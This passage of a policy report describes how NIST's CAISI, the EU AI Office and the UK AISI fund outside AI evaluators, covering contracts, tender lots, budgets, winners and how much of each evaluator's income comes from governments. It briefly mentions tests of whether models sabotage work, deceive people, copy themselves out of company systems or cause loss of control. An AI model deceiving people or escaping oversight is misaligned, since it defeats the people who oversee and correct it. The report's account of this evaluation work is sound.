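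By June 2026, NIST had obligated about $9.7 million to the company across all its orders under the larger contract. Those orders could be worth up to $12.4 million. The AI order makes up about a sixth of that total, so testing models is probably a sideline for this supplier too. HigherGov now lists the company as Tharros Defense, under the same federal identification number.

NIST had also reserved the larger contract for small businesses, a practice known as a set-aside. Federal rules require a small business to operate for profit, so nonprofits such as METR can't win these contracts, however few people they employ. A company with far more staff than METR can qualify if it is within the size limit for its industry.

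A nonprofit can still work as a subcontractor. In a notice about a different purchase, NIST (2025) explained that the winner of a set-aside can usually pass on no more than half of the government's money to firms that would not themselves have qualified. Under that limit, a nonprofit such as METR could receive up to about $1.05 million from the Analygence order. HigherGov lists no subcontracts under the order.

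Set-asides are meant to help small companies compete with large ones, and they probably do little harm in most federal purchases. In AI testing, however, they exclude many of the few specialists. The chemistry and biology competition had no set-aside, so SecureBio could win an agreement in its own name.

### Purchases that NIST has explored

NIST has looked into at least three other purchases for the centre, publishing a "sources sought" notice each time. Agencies use these notices to find out who could do a job, without committing to hire anyone who replies. None of the notices appears to have led to an award.

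The notice with the explanation of set-asides dates from March 2025 and suited METR best. NIST wanted tests of whether models can do software engineering and AI research, including data on how long the same tasks take human experts, which is METR's speciality. It also wanted to test whether models could sabotage the work, deceive people or copy themselves out of a company's systems. Organisations of any size could reply, but they had ten days and needed experience of assessing frontier models.

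NIST also told potential bidders that they would need an active registration in the government's supplier database for a bid to be considered, and that registering could take several weeks. This favours organisations that register early. SecureBio registered in March 2023, more than two years before it won its agreement.

In September 2025 NIST published its *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* to find companies that could produce, label and translate data for testing AI systems. Replies were due by 10 October.

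The third purchase would help the centre do more testing itself. In NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (March 2026), CAISI sought a company to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company would have to make new models available within a few business days of their release, keep no record of CAISI's queries, and give CAISI direct access to the chips. NIST expected to sign a contract by the end of June 2026. The contract would pay a computing company, but outside testers might lose some work because CAISI would no longer need their help to get quick access to new models.

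### Partners that receive no money

The centre can get some outside help without paying for it, as it does through its research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), dated 27 March, announces that the two sides will study how to test AI when some of the material has to stay secret. A developer may not want to hand over its model, and a tester may not want to reveal questions that a developer could then train the model on. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets one party run an approved calculation on another party's data and see only the result. CAISI wants to find out whether such methods can support rigorous tests.

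NIST didn't mention paying OpenMined. The Stevenson-Wydler Act, the main US law on sharing the work of federal laboratories, rules out payment in its definition of these agreements, so OpenMined has to cover its own costs. NIST could still hire OpenMined under a separate contract if it followed the ordinary purchasing rules.

NIST uses the same kind of agreement with a large group, the NIST AI Consortium. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and NIST renamed and expanded it in May 2026. Any organisation may apply, including foreign ones, and there is no deadline. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* lists six planned areas of work. The closest to dangerous-capability evaluation is chemical and biological security, where NIST is restarting a group from the old consortium. Members would share approaches to measurement, so SecureBio could contribute for free some of the expertise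 that NIST pays it for under its ordering agreement. It might still join to learn what other testers are doing and to influence methods that NIST may later recommend.

Members also may not go beyond a short paragraph NIST has written about the consortium when they describe their participation in public. NIST asks them to submit opinion pieces for clearance before publication. The FAQs do not make clear whether an article about a member's own research would need clearance too.

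Individuals can work with the centre in other ways. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to apply for federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. Guest researchers usually stay on their own employer's payroll, so an evaluator that sends one is in effect lending the government a member of staff.

### The centre's budget

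The centre buys little partly because its budget is small. It has $11 million a year, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. NIST asked Congress for another $16 million for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, for a total of $27 million. Even that would be much less than the additional £120 million that the British government has promised AISI, although that money may have to last several years.

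*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation of the request, gives a slightly higher total of $28 million. The difference is almost certainly a $947,000 inflation adjustment for NIST's AI work as a whole, which brings the requested increase from $16.053 million to exactly the $17 million in the slides.

NIST broke down the increase by type of spending:

| Type of spending | Proposed increase |
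|---|---|
| Outside services and research contracts | $5,095,000 |
| Pay and benefits for new staff | $5,083,000 |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | $1,918,000 |
| Equipment | $1,833,000 |
| Grants | $829,000 |
| Everything else | $1,295,000 |
| **Total** | **$16,053,000** |

The first line is good news for outside testers. It covers a single year and about equals the combined ceilings of the chemistry and biology agreements and the Analygence order. Testers would not get all of it, because the same categories probably also have to cover costs such as model hosting. The grants line is a change for the centre, which has so far relied on contracts and unpaid agreements. Its $829,000 would pay for only a handful of projects at the size of AISI's Challenge Fund grants.

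The second line would let the centre do more itself. NIST wants to create 34 posts, including five for evaluation scientists and two for senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity, a field close to the expertise it buys from Analygence. The more senior scientists would earn $169,279 a year, so SecureBio's entire order is worth about two of those annual salaries. NIST told Congress that the centre would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

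Congress had not settled the 2027 budget when Gates and Szakal spoke. The House's draft gave NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the $729.2 million the administration had requested. That total does not show how much the House intended for CAISI.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a separate bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law. At the moment a Commerce Secretary can reorganise the centre without Congress, as Lutnick did in 2025, which makes a five-year agreement with it less dependable. Lawmakers also wanted to authorise funding for the centre, but an authorisation wouldn't by itself provide any money, because Congress has to do that in its yearly spending laws.

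## How does the EU AI Office pay outside testers?

The EU AI Office pays outside testers mainly through one tender, "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", worth about €9 million. The European Commission split the tender into six lots. The winners include specialists such as METR and SecureBio as well as large consultancies such as Capgemini. At least two of the contracts last about three years, far longer than most of AISI's. The Commission can also pay individual experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, under rules that took effect in August 2026.

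### From notice to contract

The Commission announced the tender in April 2025 and put its value at €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Organisations could not bid yet, but the notice gave them time to look for partners. The formal call followed on 10 July, with the estimate raised to €9.33 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a page on licitatia.ro, a Romanian site that republishes tenders. It is unclear which lot got the extra €250,000.

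Bids were due on 25 August 2025, 46 days after the call and in the middle of the Brussels summer break. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). The Commission awarded contracts late that year, and work on at least one lot started in January 2026, more than four months after the deadline. NIST took about as long to place its first order with SecureBio after receiving bids, but AISI's call-offs can start within weeks of the bidding deadline.

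The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, assigns one kind of risk to each of the first five lots. Lot 1 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and Lot 2 covers cyber offence, the use of AI to attack computer systems. Lot 3 covers loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Lot 4 covers models harmfully manipulating people. Lot 5 covers "sociotechnical" risks, which include damage to democratic processes and other disruption of society. Lot 6 instead covers the software and cloud support for testing AI agents, along with a method for using both.

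Splitting the work into lots let a biosecurity group bid for Lot 1 without expertise in elections. It also means the Office has to manage up to six sets of contractors and make their results comparable.

### What the contractors have to do

The contractors for the five risk lots do much the same six tasks, in varying amounts. They begin by holding workshops with the Office's staff to work out how a model could contribute to a disaster. For a biological attack, they might list the steps between choosing a pathogen and releasing it, and mark the ones where an untrained person would normally fail. They also set thresholds, such as a score on a laboratory test above which a model counts as helping an untrained person past one of those steps. If the Office agrees on a threshold before it tests a model, the developer will find it harder to argue later that the score was too low to matter.

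The second task is to build new tests, which stay private to the Commission, and the third is to fit existing public tests into the same framework. SecureBio (2026) plans to do both by adding its Virology Capabilities Test and writing new tests for biological threats that existing ones miss. It will also test human experts so that officials can compare their scores with a model's. Adapting a public test is quicker and cheaper than writing one, but a developer may have trained its model on the questions, so a high score could reflect memory more than skill.

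Fourth, the contractors write a standard procedure for assessing a risk and a template for reporting the results. This probably matters more to the AI Office than it would to AISI, because a company may contest the findings. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a company facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can also see most of the Commission's file, so they may examine a contractor's test report in detail unless the Commission treats it as an internal document.

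The fifth task is to carry out complex evaluations, including red-teaming and uplift studies, when the Office asks for them. Finally, the contractors regularly brief the Office on new models, incidents and safeguards, and on new ways to get the best performance out of a model.

Lot 6 should help the other contractors work together by providing a shared interface for testing agents. These tests require a simulated computer, tools for the agent to use and a record of everything it does. If each group of contractors built its own setup, the Office might have to learn five systems and could struggle to compare their results. A shared interface avoids that if it is ready early enough for the other groups to build on it.

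### The powers that the tests serve

The Commission bought this help to use its powers under three articles of the AI Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether companies comply, and the briefings and risk models support that monitoring. Article 92 lets it evaluate models, which requires tests and people to run them. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The Commission will need good evidence before making any of these requests, so the thresholds and the reporting template are useful here too.

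These powers were not yet in force when the contractors started. The Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). They include the power to access models and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The detailed rules for evaluations took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

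The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model on only two grounds. The Office may check a company's compliance if the documents it obtained under Article 91 are not enough, or it may investigate a "systemic" risk, one that could affect the whole EU. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about internal testing and safeguards before it requests access to the model.

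The July regulation allows the Commission to demand the source code, the model's trained parameters and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission may also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. AISI and the American centre, by contrast, have to negotiate access with developers. A tester working for the AI Office might therefore run experiments that it could not run for the other two, such as changing a model's internal state while the model works.

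In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, for example by temporarily keeping a model off the market, if it has initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. Neither this power nor Article 92 makes testing compulsory before release. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, suggests that the contractors' work could lead to compulsory audits before the most capable models go into use.

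### Independent experts

The July regulation gives the Commission three ways to find the independent experts it may appoint under Article 92:

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest, and it can use the replies to set up a standing list from which it appoints experts without a further competition.
- It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel, a group of independent specialists who advise the Office and can alert it to dangerous models.
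- It can buy the evaluation through ordinary EU procurement.

Panel members should receive "adequate remuneration" for this kind of work when the AI Office requests it, according to the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The panel is therefore a second way for EU money to reach outside testers, although the money goes to individuals rather than organisations. It should also be quicker than a tender, because the Commission has already chosen the members.

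Experts must be independent of AI companies. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the past 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out. The Commission must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for it before, which suggests it can regard frequent work for the regulator as a problem too. The company under evaluation can object to the choice of expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.

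It is unclear whether the tender's contractors can act as independent experts without a separate appointment. The Commission chose them through procurement, and their contracts cover evaluations on demand. But it chose them before it wrote these rules, and some, such as Epoch AI, also work for AI companies. The simplest arrangement would be for contractors to build the tests and for the Office's staff or separately appointed experts to run them on the models of a company under investigation.

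### Who won

The best-documented winner is FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that does research on AI safety and red-teaming. It leads the group that won Lot 1 of tender EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its main partners are SecureBio and the Paris nonprofit SaferAI. Of the three subcontractors, GovAI, a British research centre, models threats; Nemesys Insights provides knowledge of CBRN weapons; and EquiStamp, an American company, builds the tests. The work lasts three years.

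The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, relying on EU procurement records, reports that the Commission hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI in late 2025 for work on loss of control. The article does not give a lot number, but the work almost certainly falls under Lot 3, the only lot about loss of control. METR describes its part as technical assistance with the Office's "approach and technical methods for assessing loss of control risks". Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the Office as a 2026 client for "Technical Consultations". The three probably bid together, but it is not clear which of them leads.

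Lot 5 went to a group led by Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, which announced the project in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The other members are TNO (a Dutch research organisation), Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark, with academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis Group had already helped the Office prepare its first Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

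The match for Lot 2 is less certain. Capgemini (2026), a French consulting and technology company, announced on 5 November 2026 that the Commission had chosen it to lead a group on AI safety and cyber risks. Its partners are Wavestone, another French consultancy, and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. According to Woollacott, Capgemini will model the risks of cyber offence, build evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and carry out assessments on demand. This almost exactly matches the work in Lot 2, so Capgemini very probably won it.

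But Capgemini announced its award nine months after FAR.AI and Technopolis announced theirs. It may just have been slow to publicise it. If the Commission did award this lot that late, the Office got its enforcement powers in August without its main outside help on hacking, in a year when cyber attacks by AI were among regulators' biggest worries.

FAR.AI also says it is a red-teaming subcontractor in Lot 4, but does not name the leader. None of these organisations has announced winning Lot 6. The Commission normally publishes an award notice listing the winner of every lot, so the Lot 4 leader and the Lot 6 winner should both be on the public record.

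The budgets in this table are the Commission's estimates from April 2025.

| Lot | Estimated budget | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | €1,800,000 | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2,000,000 | Very probably Capgemini (leader), Wavestone and LNE |
| 3. Loss of control | €1,800,000 | METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI, matched by subject |
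| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1,200,000 | Leader not named in these announcements; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1,200,000 | Technopolis Group (leader), TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark |
| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | €1,080,000 | Not named in these announcements |
| **Total** | **€9,080,000** | |

If Lot 1's budget covers all three years, it comes to €600,000 a year for six organisations, an average of €100,000 each. The split is almost certainly uneven, because the leader has more to do than a subcontractor. NIST's chemistry and biology agreements work out at about the same, $120,000 a year for each of five suppliers. The €600,000 also has to cover all six tasks, and a single laboratory uplift study with a hundred volunteers could use up a large part of it. The Office will probably order few such studies, or pay extra for them.

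The same few specialists appear repeatedly. SecureBio works for both the American centre and the AI Office, SaferAI works for both AISI and the AI Office, and EquiStamp and FAR.AI are each involved in two of the EU's lots. Governments probably benefit somewhat, because a supplier can use what it learned from one customer in its work for the next. But a weakness in one organisation's methods could end up in several governments' tests.

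### Why American organisations could win

The EU AI Office hired American nonprofits to help it police mostly American companies. The Commission's tenders are usually open to bidders from the EU and from countries covered by the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, including the US and the UK. Members of the agreement open many public contracts to each other's suppliers. The Digital Europe Programme lets the Commission restrict participation for security reasons, but any restrictions in this case did not exclude FAR.AI or METR.

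The Commission does not seem to have reserved the most sensitive work for European suppliers. All three members of the cyber group are French, but an American nonprofit leads the lot on CBRN threats, which are at least as sensitive. The American winners probably succeeded because they had already built what the Commission needed. SecureBio had a virology test ready to adapt, and METR had spent years measuring what agents can do on their own. Few European organisations could offer the same.

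The tender also let the Office use people it could not normally hire. The Commission generally employs only EU citizens, but it can buy services from an organisation in California whose staff do not meet that requirement.

### The burden of bidding

Before the deadline, some people in AI safety feared that the usual consultancies would win everything, because they knew the paperwork far better than the specialists did. The fear was reasonable, since Commission tenders typically require evidence of a bidder's finances and past projects, which a young nonprofit may not have. The documents can also be long. The specifications for another tender from the same department of the European Commission, for two public chatbots about EU digital laws, run to more than 60 pages.

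A joint bid makes this easier, since the Commission usually assesses a group's finances and experience as a whole. Partners can also share the writing, and a small organisation can join as a subcontractor and leave most of the forms to the group's leader. This may be why nearly all the known winners bid in groups. But members of a group are usually liable for each other's work, so a nonprofit has to trust its partners to deliver.

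Specialists in AI safety won two of the four lots with known winners, and consultancies lead the other two. The consultancies did best in cybersecurity and the effects of technology on society, where the work overlaps with their normal business. METR and SecureBio, neither of which is among AISI's known contractors, got work from the AI Office. They evidently managed the EU's paperwork, but organisations that it put off would not appear in a list of winners.

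### The Office's own staff

The Office needs contractors partly because it has struggled to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had just over 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. It seems to have missed that target, since Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports just over 140 staff in 2026, before the new powers took effect in August. More than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

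Transformer found three main obstacles to hiring. The Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000. These are good for Brussels, especially given the low taxes that EU staff pay, but far below those at the leading AI companies. Hiring took several months, so some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The citizenship rule and political pressure to balance nationalities shrank the pool further. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality and pay more than normal civil service rates. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI that year.

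The next round of recruitment could bring some of the contractors' work in-house. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 posts in 2027, if the budget allows. Some recruits will be lawyers and administrators, but the technology specialists will develop benchmarks and run evaluations. The Commission wants experts in CBRN, cyber, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the subjects of the first four lots. Other recruits may help manage contracts with the office's many suppliers.

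The tender is fairly small compared with this recruitment. It comes to about €3 million a year over three years, enough to pay roughly thirty salaries at the top of the range Transformer reported, or fewer after contractors' overheads. The new posts start with one-year contracts and can last at most six years in total. The Office may therefore lose its own specialists about as often as it changes contractors, so it will need good records of how each test works.

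The Office can also get help from other EU bodies. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, are testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Tests by these bodies don't require a tender, so they could take over some routine work from outside suppliers.

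No second tender for testing models appears to have followed so far. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published by the Office, covers how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks experts about "embedded" evaluations, which presumably means testers working inside an AI company. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in the leading companies. If the Commission agrees, it will need people who can spend months at a developer's offices, and the current contracts may not provide enough money for that.

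## How much of an evaluator's income comes from governments?

Known government payments probably make up about 2% to 6% of a year's income for METR, Epoch AI, FAR.AI and SecureBio, and philanthropic donors provide most of the rest. For Rethink Priorities, however, one AISI contract could be worth up to a third of its 2024 income. These shares are estimates because the award and income figures come from separate records, often for different years.

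American nonprofits publish an annual tax return, Form 990, which separates two kinds of income. "Contributions" are donations and grants, including government grants. "Program service revenue" is what an organisation earns by selling its work, and would normally include a contract with NIST or the EU AI Office. The 2024 returns predate almost all of the EU and US money. Comparing newer awards with 2024 income probably overstates the government share somewhat, because some evaluators have grown quickly (SecureBio's income rose 70% in 2024).

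### METR and Epoch AI

METR says it is funded by donations. It thanks foundations, pooled funds, individuals and AISI in the same list of supporters. It mentions its contract with the EU AI Office separately, as "a small part of our income". AI companies also give METR a lot of free access to their models, but METR has not published an estimate of what that access is worth.

METR's 2024 tax return fits this account. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of the return, gives total revenue of $13,639,155, of which 99.7% was contributions and the rest investment income. METR reported no income from services that year, which means it reported none from government contracts. Any grant from AISI would be counted under contributions, which the summary does not break down.

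AISI appears among the donors, which suggests that it gave METR a grant. That would also explain why METR does not appear in DSIT's contract notices. METR does not give the amount. DSIT limited Challenge Fund grants to £200,000 per project, so a single grant from that fund would have been at most about 2% of METR's 2024 income, but AISI may have funded METR another way, with a different limit.

The upper limit on the EU money is easier to estimate. The Commission valued the whole loss-of-control lot at an estimated €1.8 million. If that contract lasts three years, as at least two of the others do, it pays €600,000 a year, or about $690,000 at $1.15 to the euro. METR shares the work with Epoch AI and EquiStamp. Even if METR received all the money, the contract would add about 5% to its 2024 income, so "small" seems a fair description.

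One philanthropic award was about eight times as large as the entire lot. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced roughly $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED. METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, which presumably makes a large donor harder to replace.

Epoch AI's list of funders is more detailed. In October 2026, Epoch received $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. That is about 11 times the estimated value of the EU lot. Coefficient Giving's listed grants to Epoch since June 2022 total $47.8 million. The latest grant may have to last several years, but over three years it would still come to $7.6 million a year.

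Epoch also names the EU AI Office, DSIT and Britain's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) as clients, but doesn't say how much they paid. It says it may leave out work worth less than $30,000, so each probably paid at least that much.

Epoch's own tax return for 2024 is a poor guide to its finances because Epoch was still a project of Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor, which received and managed donations on its behalf. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, a page of data from the return, shows income of only $180,010, of which $100,000 came from services. These figures make Epoch look tiny and mostly funded by clients, but Coefficient Giving gave $4.1 million for its work in April 2024.

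Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive people, had the same arrangement. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) lists a balance of $1.9 million in unspent donations for Apollo at the end of 2024. The accounts do not show how much Apollo received that year or whether any of it came from a government, so the share of its income that came from governments is unknown.

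### Dividing one EU lot among six organisations

The CBRN lot averages €100,000 a year for each of its six organisations (€1,800,000 ÷ 3 years ÷ 6), but they are unlikely to share it equally. In a hypothetical split, FAR.AI, the leader, would get 40% (€240,000 a year), its partners SecureBio and SaferAI would get 20% each (€120,000), and the three subcontractors would share the remaining 20% equally (€40,000 each). The amounts will vary from year to year because the Commission orders the complex evaluations only when it wants them. The €1.8 million is an estimate from before the bidding, so the winning group may have bid less.

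FAR.AI can't be relying heavily on government money. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which draws on tax returns, records about $8.2 million in grants to FAR.AI in 2024 and $15.4 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 money came from the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages other people's donations, so the original donor may not be public. FAR.AI's consulting policy, *We are committed to transparency*, limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its revenue. The policy sets no limit on government money, but allows FAR.AI to work for governments free of charge.

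SecureBio has the most government work of the four. Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, another summary of tax data, gives its 2024 income as $7,324,329, with 93% from contributions and nothing from government grants. Its income from services rose from $18,529 in 2023 to $326,249 in 2024, but the summary does not name the customers. NIST's October 2025 order, for $331,800, was worth slightly more than all of SecureBio's 2024 income from services. Grantable lists a much larger sum, $1.9 million over 2023 and 2024, from a single foundation, Good Ventures, which also provides much of Coefficient Giving's money.

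The table below gives METR and Epoch a third each of the loss-of-control lot and uses the 40% and 20% shares for FAR.AI and SecureBio. It also assumes that SecureBio earned the whole NIST order within one year.

| Evaluator | Yearly income | Estimated government money a year | Share | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million (2024) | $230,000 | 1.7% | AISI's support |
| Epoch AI | $11.6 million (2026 donations, with the October grant spread over three years) | $230,000 | 2.0% | Any new work for DSIT or ARIA |
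| FAR.AI | $8.2 million (2024 grants only) | $276,000 | 3.4% | Its work on the manipulation lot |
| SecureBio | $7.3 million (2024) | $470,000 | 6.4% | Any later NIST orders |

The split of the EU money is guesswork, but doubling every EU figure would still leave all four below 10%.

Some of the same organisations can receive at least as much money from industry as from governments. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, including Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists paid into the fund. The average grant was at least $455,000, while an average member of the EU's CBRN group would receive about $345,000 over all three years. The Forum did not publish individual amounts, so SecureBio's grant may have been well below the average.

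### Why an award can overstate income

An award's headline value can be several times larger than the income an evaluator can plan on. The clearest case is the $3 million ceiling on NIST's chemistry and biology agreements. If SecureBio received the full amount in one year, it would equal 41% of the organisation's 2024 income, but the only order on record equals 4.5% of that income.

Rethink Priorities also reports that most of its contracts begin and end within a single year. At the end of 2024, it expected to earn about $621,000 more from contracts it had already signed, including work that customers had paid for in advance. That was about 3% of its income for the year. It also held $10.4 million in unspent donations for particular purposes, $6.6 million of which belonged to sponsored projects such as Epoch.

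When a go-between such as Smarter Society holds the contract, the organisation named in the award notice may keep only part of the money. The same can happen within a group of bidders. If the Commission pays FAR.AI, as the group's leader, and FAR.AI pays its partners, FAR.AI's accounts could include the partners' shares as income. Adding up the income of all six members would then count some of the money twice.

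Payment on delivery also causes a delay. Rethink Priorities records income from a contract only when it completes an agreed piece of work, such as a report. In 2024, it recorded $1,909,530 from contracts but received only $1,216,361 in cash from customers. Customers had paid for some of that year's work earlier and still owed money for some of the rest. A government contract signed in December may therefore add nothing to that year's income, even though the evaluator has already started paying people to do the work.

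### Rethink Priorities, where one contract is large

Rethink Priorities had little government income in 2024. Research contracts provided 9% of its $20.6 million total income, and its accounts describe the customers as various nonprofits. The line for government grants is blank in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025).

That began to change in December 2024, when DSIT gave it a £545,000 contract to build "capture the flag" tests for AISI (Contracts Finder, 2025). In these tests, a model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Each test was to measure a single skill needed for a cyber attack. The order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), calls the tests "private", presumably because a model could learn the answers if they were public. The work was due to finish by the end of September 2025. This contract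 brings AISI's known purchases of testing and related work to eleven, worth about £14.9 million in total.

The contract was worth about $680,000 at the time, more than the $621,000 Rethink Priorities still expected from all its signed contracts at the end of that month. Rethink Priorities may have delivered some of the tests in December. If not, it seems to have expected less than the value in the notice.

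The £5 million contract of July 2025 is worth about $6.75 million at $1.35 to the pound, or three and a half times everything Rethink Priorities earned from contracts in 2024. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) does not give the contract's length, which greatly affects its share of annual income. The £5 million would equal 33% of the organisation's 2024 income if spent in one year, 16% a year if spread over two, and 11% a year if spread over three. If AISI spends only the £2.5 million that DSIT first estimated, these figures halve.

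Even the 33% may understate how much the contract matters, because the 2024 total includes donations for Epoch, Apollo and other sponsored projects, which Rethink Priorities can't spend on its own work. Donors had also set aside $1.6 million of its year-end balance for animal welfare research, so that money could not simply go to a team testing whether models can hack. The supplier DSIT named is the British subsidiary, which Rethink Priorities set up in 2023 to employ staff in the UK. Whichever team does the work could depend on AISI for nearly all of its income, although Rethink Priorities as a whole does not.

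## Does government money change what evaluators study?

Governments have mostly hired evaluators that already studied the risk in question, so there is little sign so far that public money has moved an established evaluator to a new subject. Rethink Priorities may be an exception, because it had no reputation for cybersecurity before AISI hired it to write hacking tests. Buyers more clearly influence which tests an evaluator builds, in what format and how quickly.

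### How a buyer steers the work

A government can steer research by choosing which risks it pays evaluators to study. The AI Security Institute's November 2024 bounty covered only tests related to autonomous systems, so a test of political persuasion, for example, would not have qualified. At the time, the institute was also testing models for hacking, chemistry and biology, and effects on society.

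AISI also asked applicants to follow its own standard for testing autonomous systems, build on its template, and supply agent scaffolding that ran in Inspect, its free testing software. A shared format makes it easier to run many tests on a new model at once. It also favours tasks that a computer can set and mark, and so probably discourages slower methods, such as watching how people use a model over several months. The European Commission wants its contractors to set risk thresholds as well as build tests, so even an evaluator that doubts whether any single score can mark the point of danger has to propose one.

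Deadlines rule out some studies. AISI planned to give bounty applicants feedback by 19 January 2025. It wanted the last finished tests by 15 March and hoped to receive most of the work a month earlier. An applicant who heard back on 19 January had at most 55 days to finish, which is too short for a laboratory uplift study with a hundred volunteers.

The go-between that AISI wanted for finding more test builders had a similar problem. DSIT (2025) gave the job to Capgemini UK, under a £1,875,000 contract that ran from 19 December 2024 to 31 March 2025. Capgemini had to find the partners before they could start, so they had even less time than that. (With this contract, AISI's known purchases of testing and related work come to twelve, worth about £16.8 million.)

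Buyers also affect which skills are worth learning. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams, including one for chemistry and biology and one for hacking, and names cybersecurity and biological security experts among the centre's staff and collaborators. The centre has no obvious role for a psychologist who studies manipulation. None of the teams was hiring when NIST updated the page on 30 September 2026, so for now the centre probably affects careers mostly through its suppliers' hiring.

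Grant applicants choose their own projects, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) is open about wanting to influence that choice. In *Our Research Agenda*, AISI plans to "drive academic, non-profit, and industry research through problem books and grants". A problem book is a list of questions the funder wants answered.

The list of priorities may change while applicants are working from it. Three months after opening the Challenge Fund, when over a hundred applications were already in, the AI Security Institute (AISI) rewrote the fund's priorities to match its new research agenda, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. People who applied in the first week had therefore written their proposals for slightly different priorities.

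### What the three bodies ask for

All three bodies pay for tests of hacking and of chemical and biological capabilities. They differ on most other subjects.

| Subject | AISI | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Contracts | Agreements with five suppliers | Lot 1, which adds radiological and nuclear threats |
| Hacking | Contracts | Order to Analygence | Lot 2 |
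| Loss of control | Contract, bounty and grants | Looked for suppliers in March 2025, no known purchase | Lot 3 |
| Manipulation of people | Own studies, with paid participants | No known purchase | Lot 4 |
| Wider harm to society | Grants | No known purchase | Lot 5 |
| Safeguards on models | Contracts and grants | Own staff | No separate lot |

The first two rows account for both of the US centre's known paid testing arrangements, but only about 42% of the EU tender's estimated budget. An evaluator that wants all three governments as customers therefore has reason to choose biology or hacking. If many evaluators do this, the three bodies could together shift the field towards those two subjects without any of them intending to.

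The American list is short because of the centre's mandate. NIST says its national security evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" allow for other risks, but it is hard to show that loss of control is "demonstrable", because nobody can demonstrate the worst outcome in advance.

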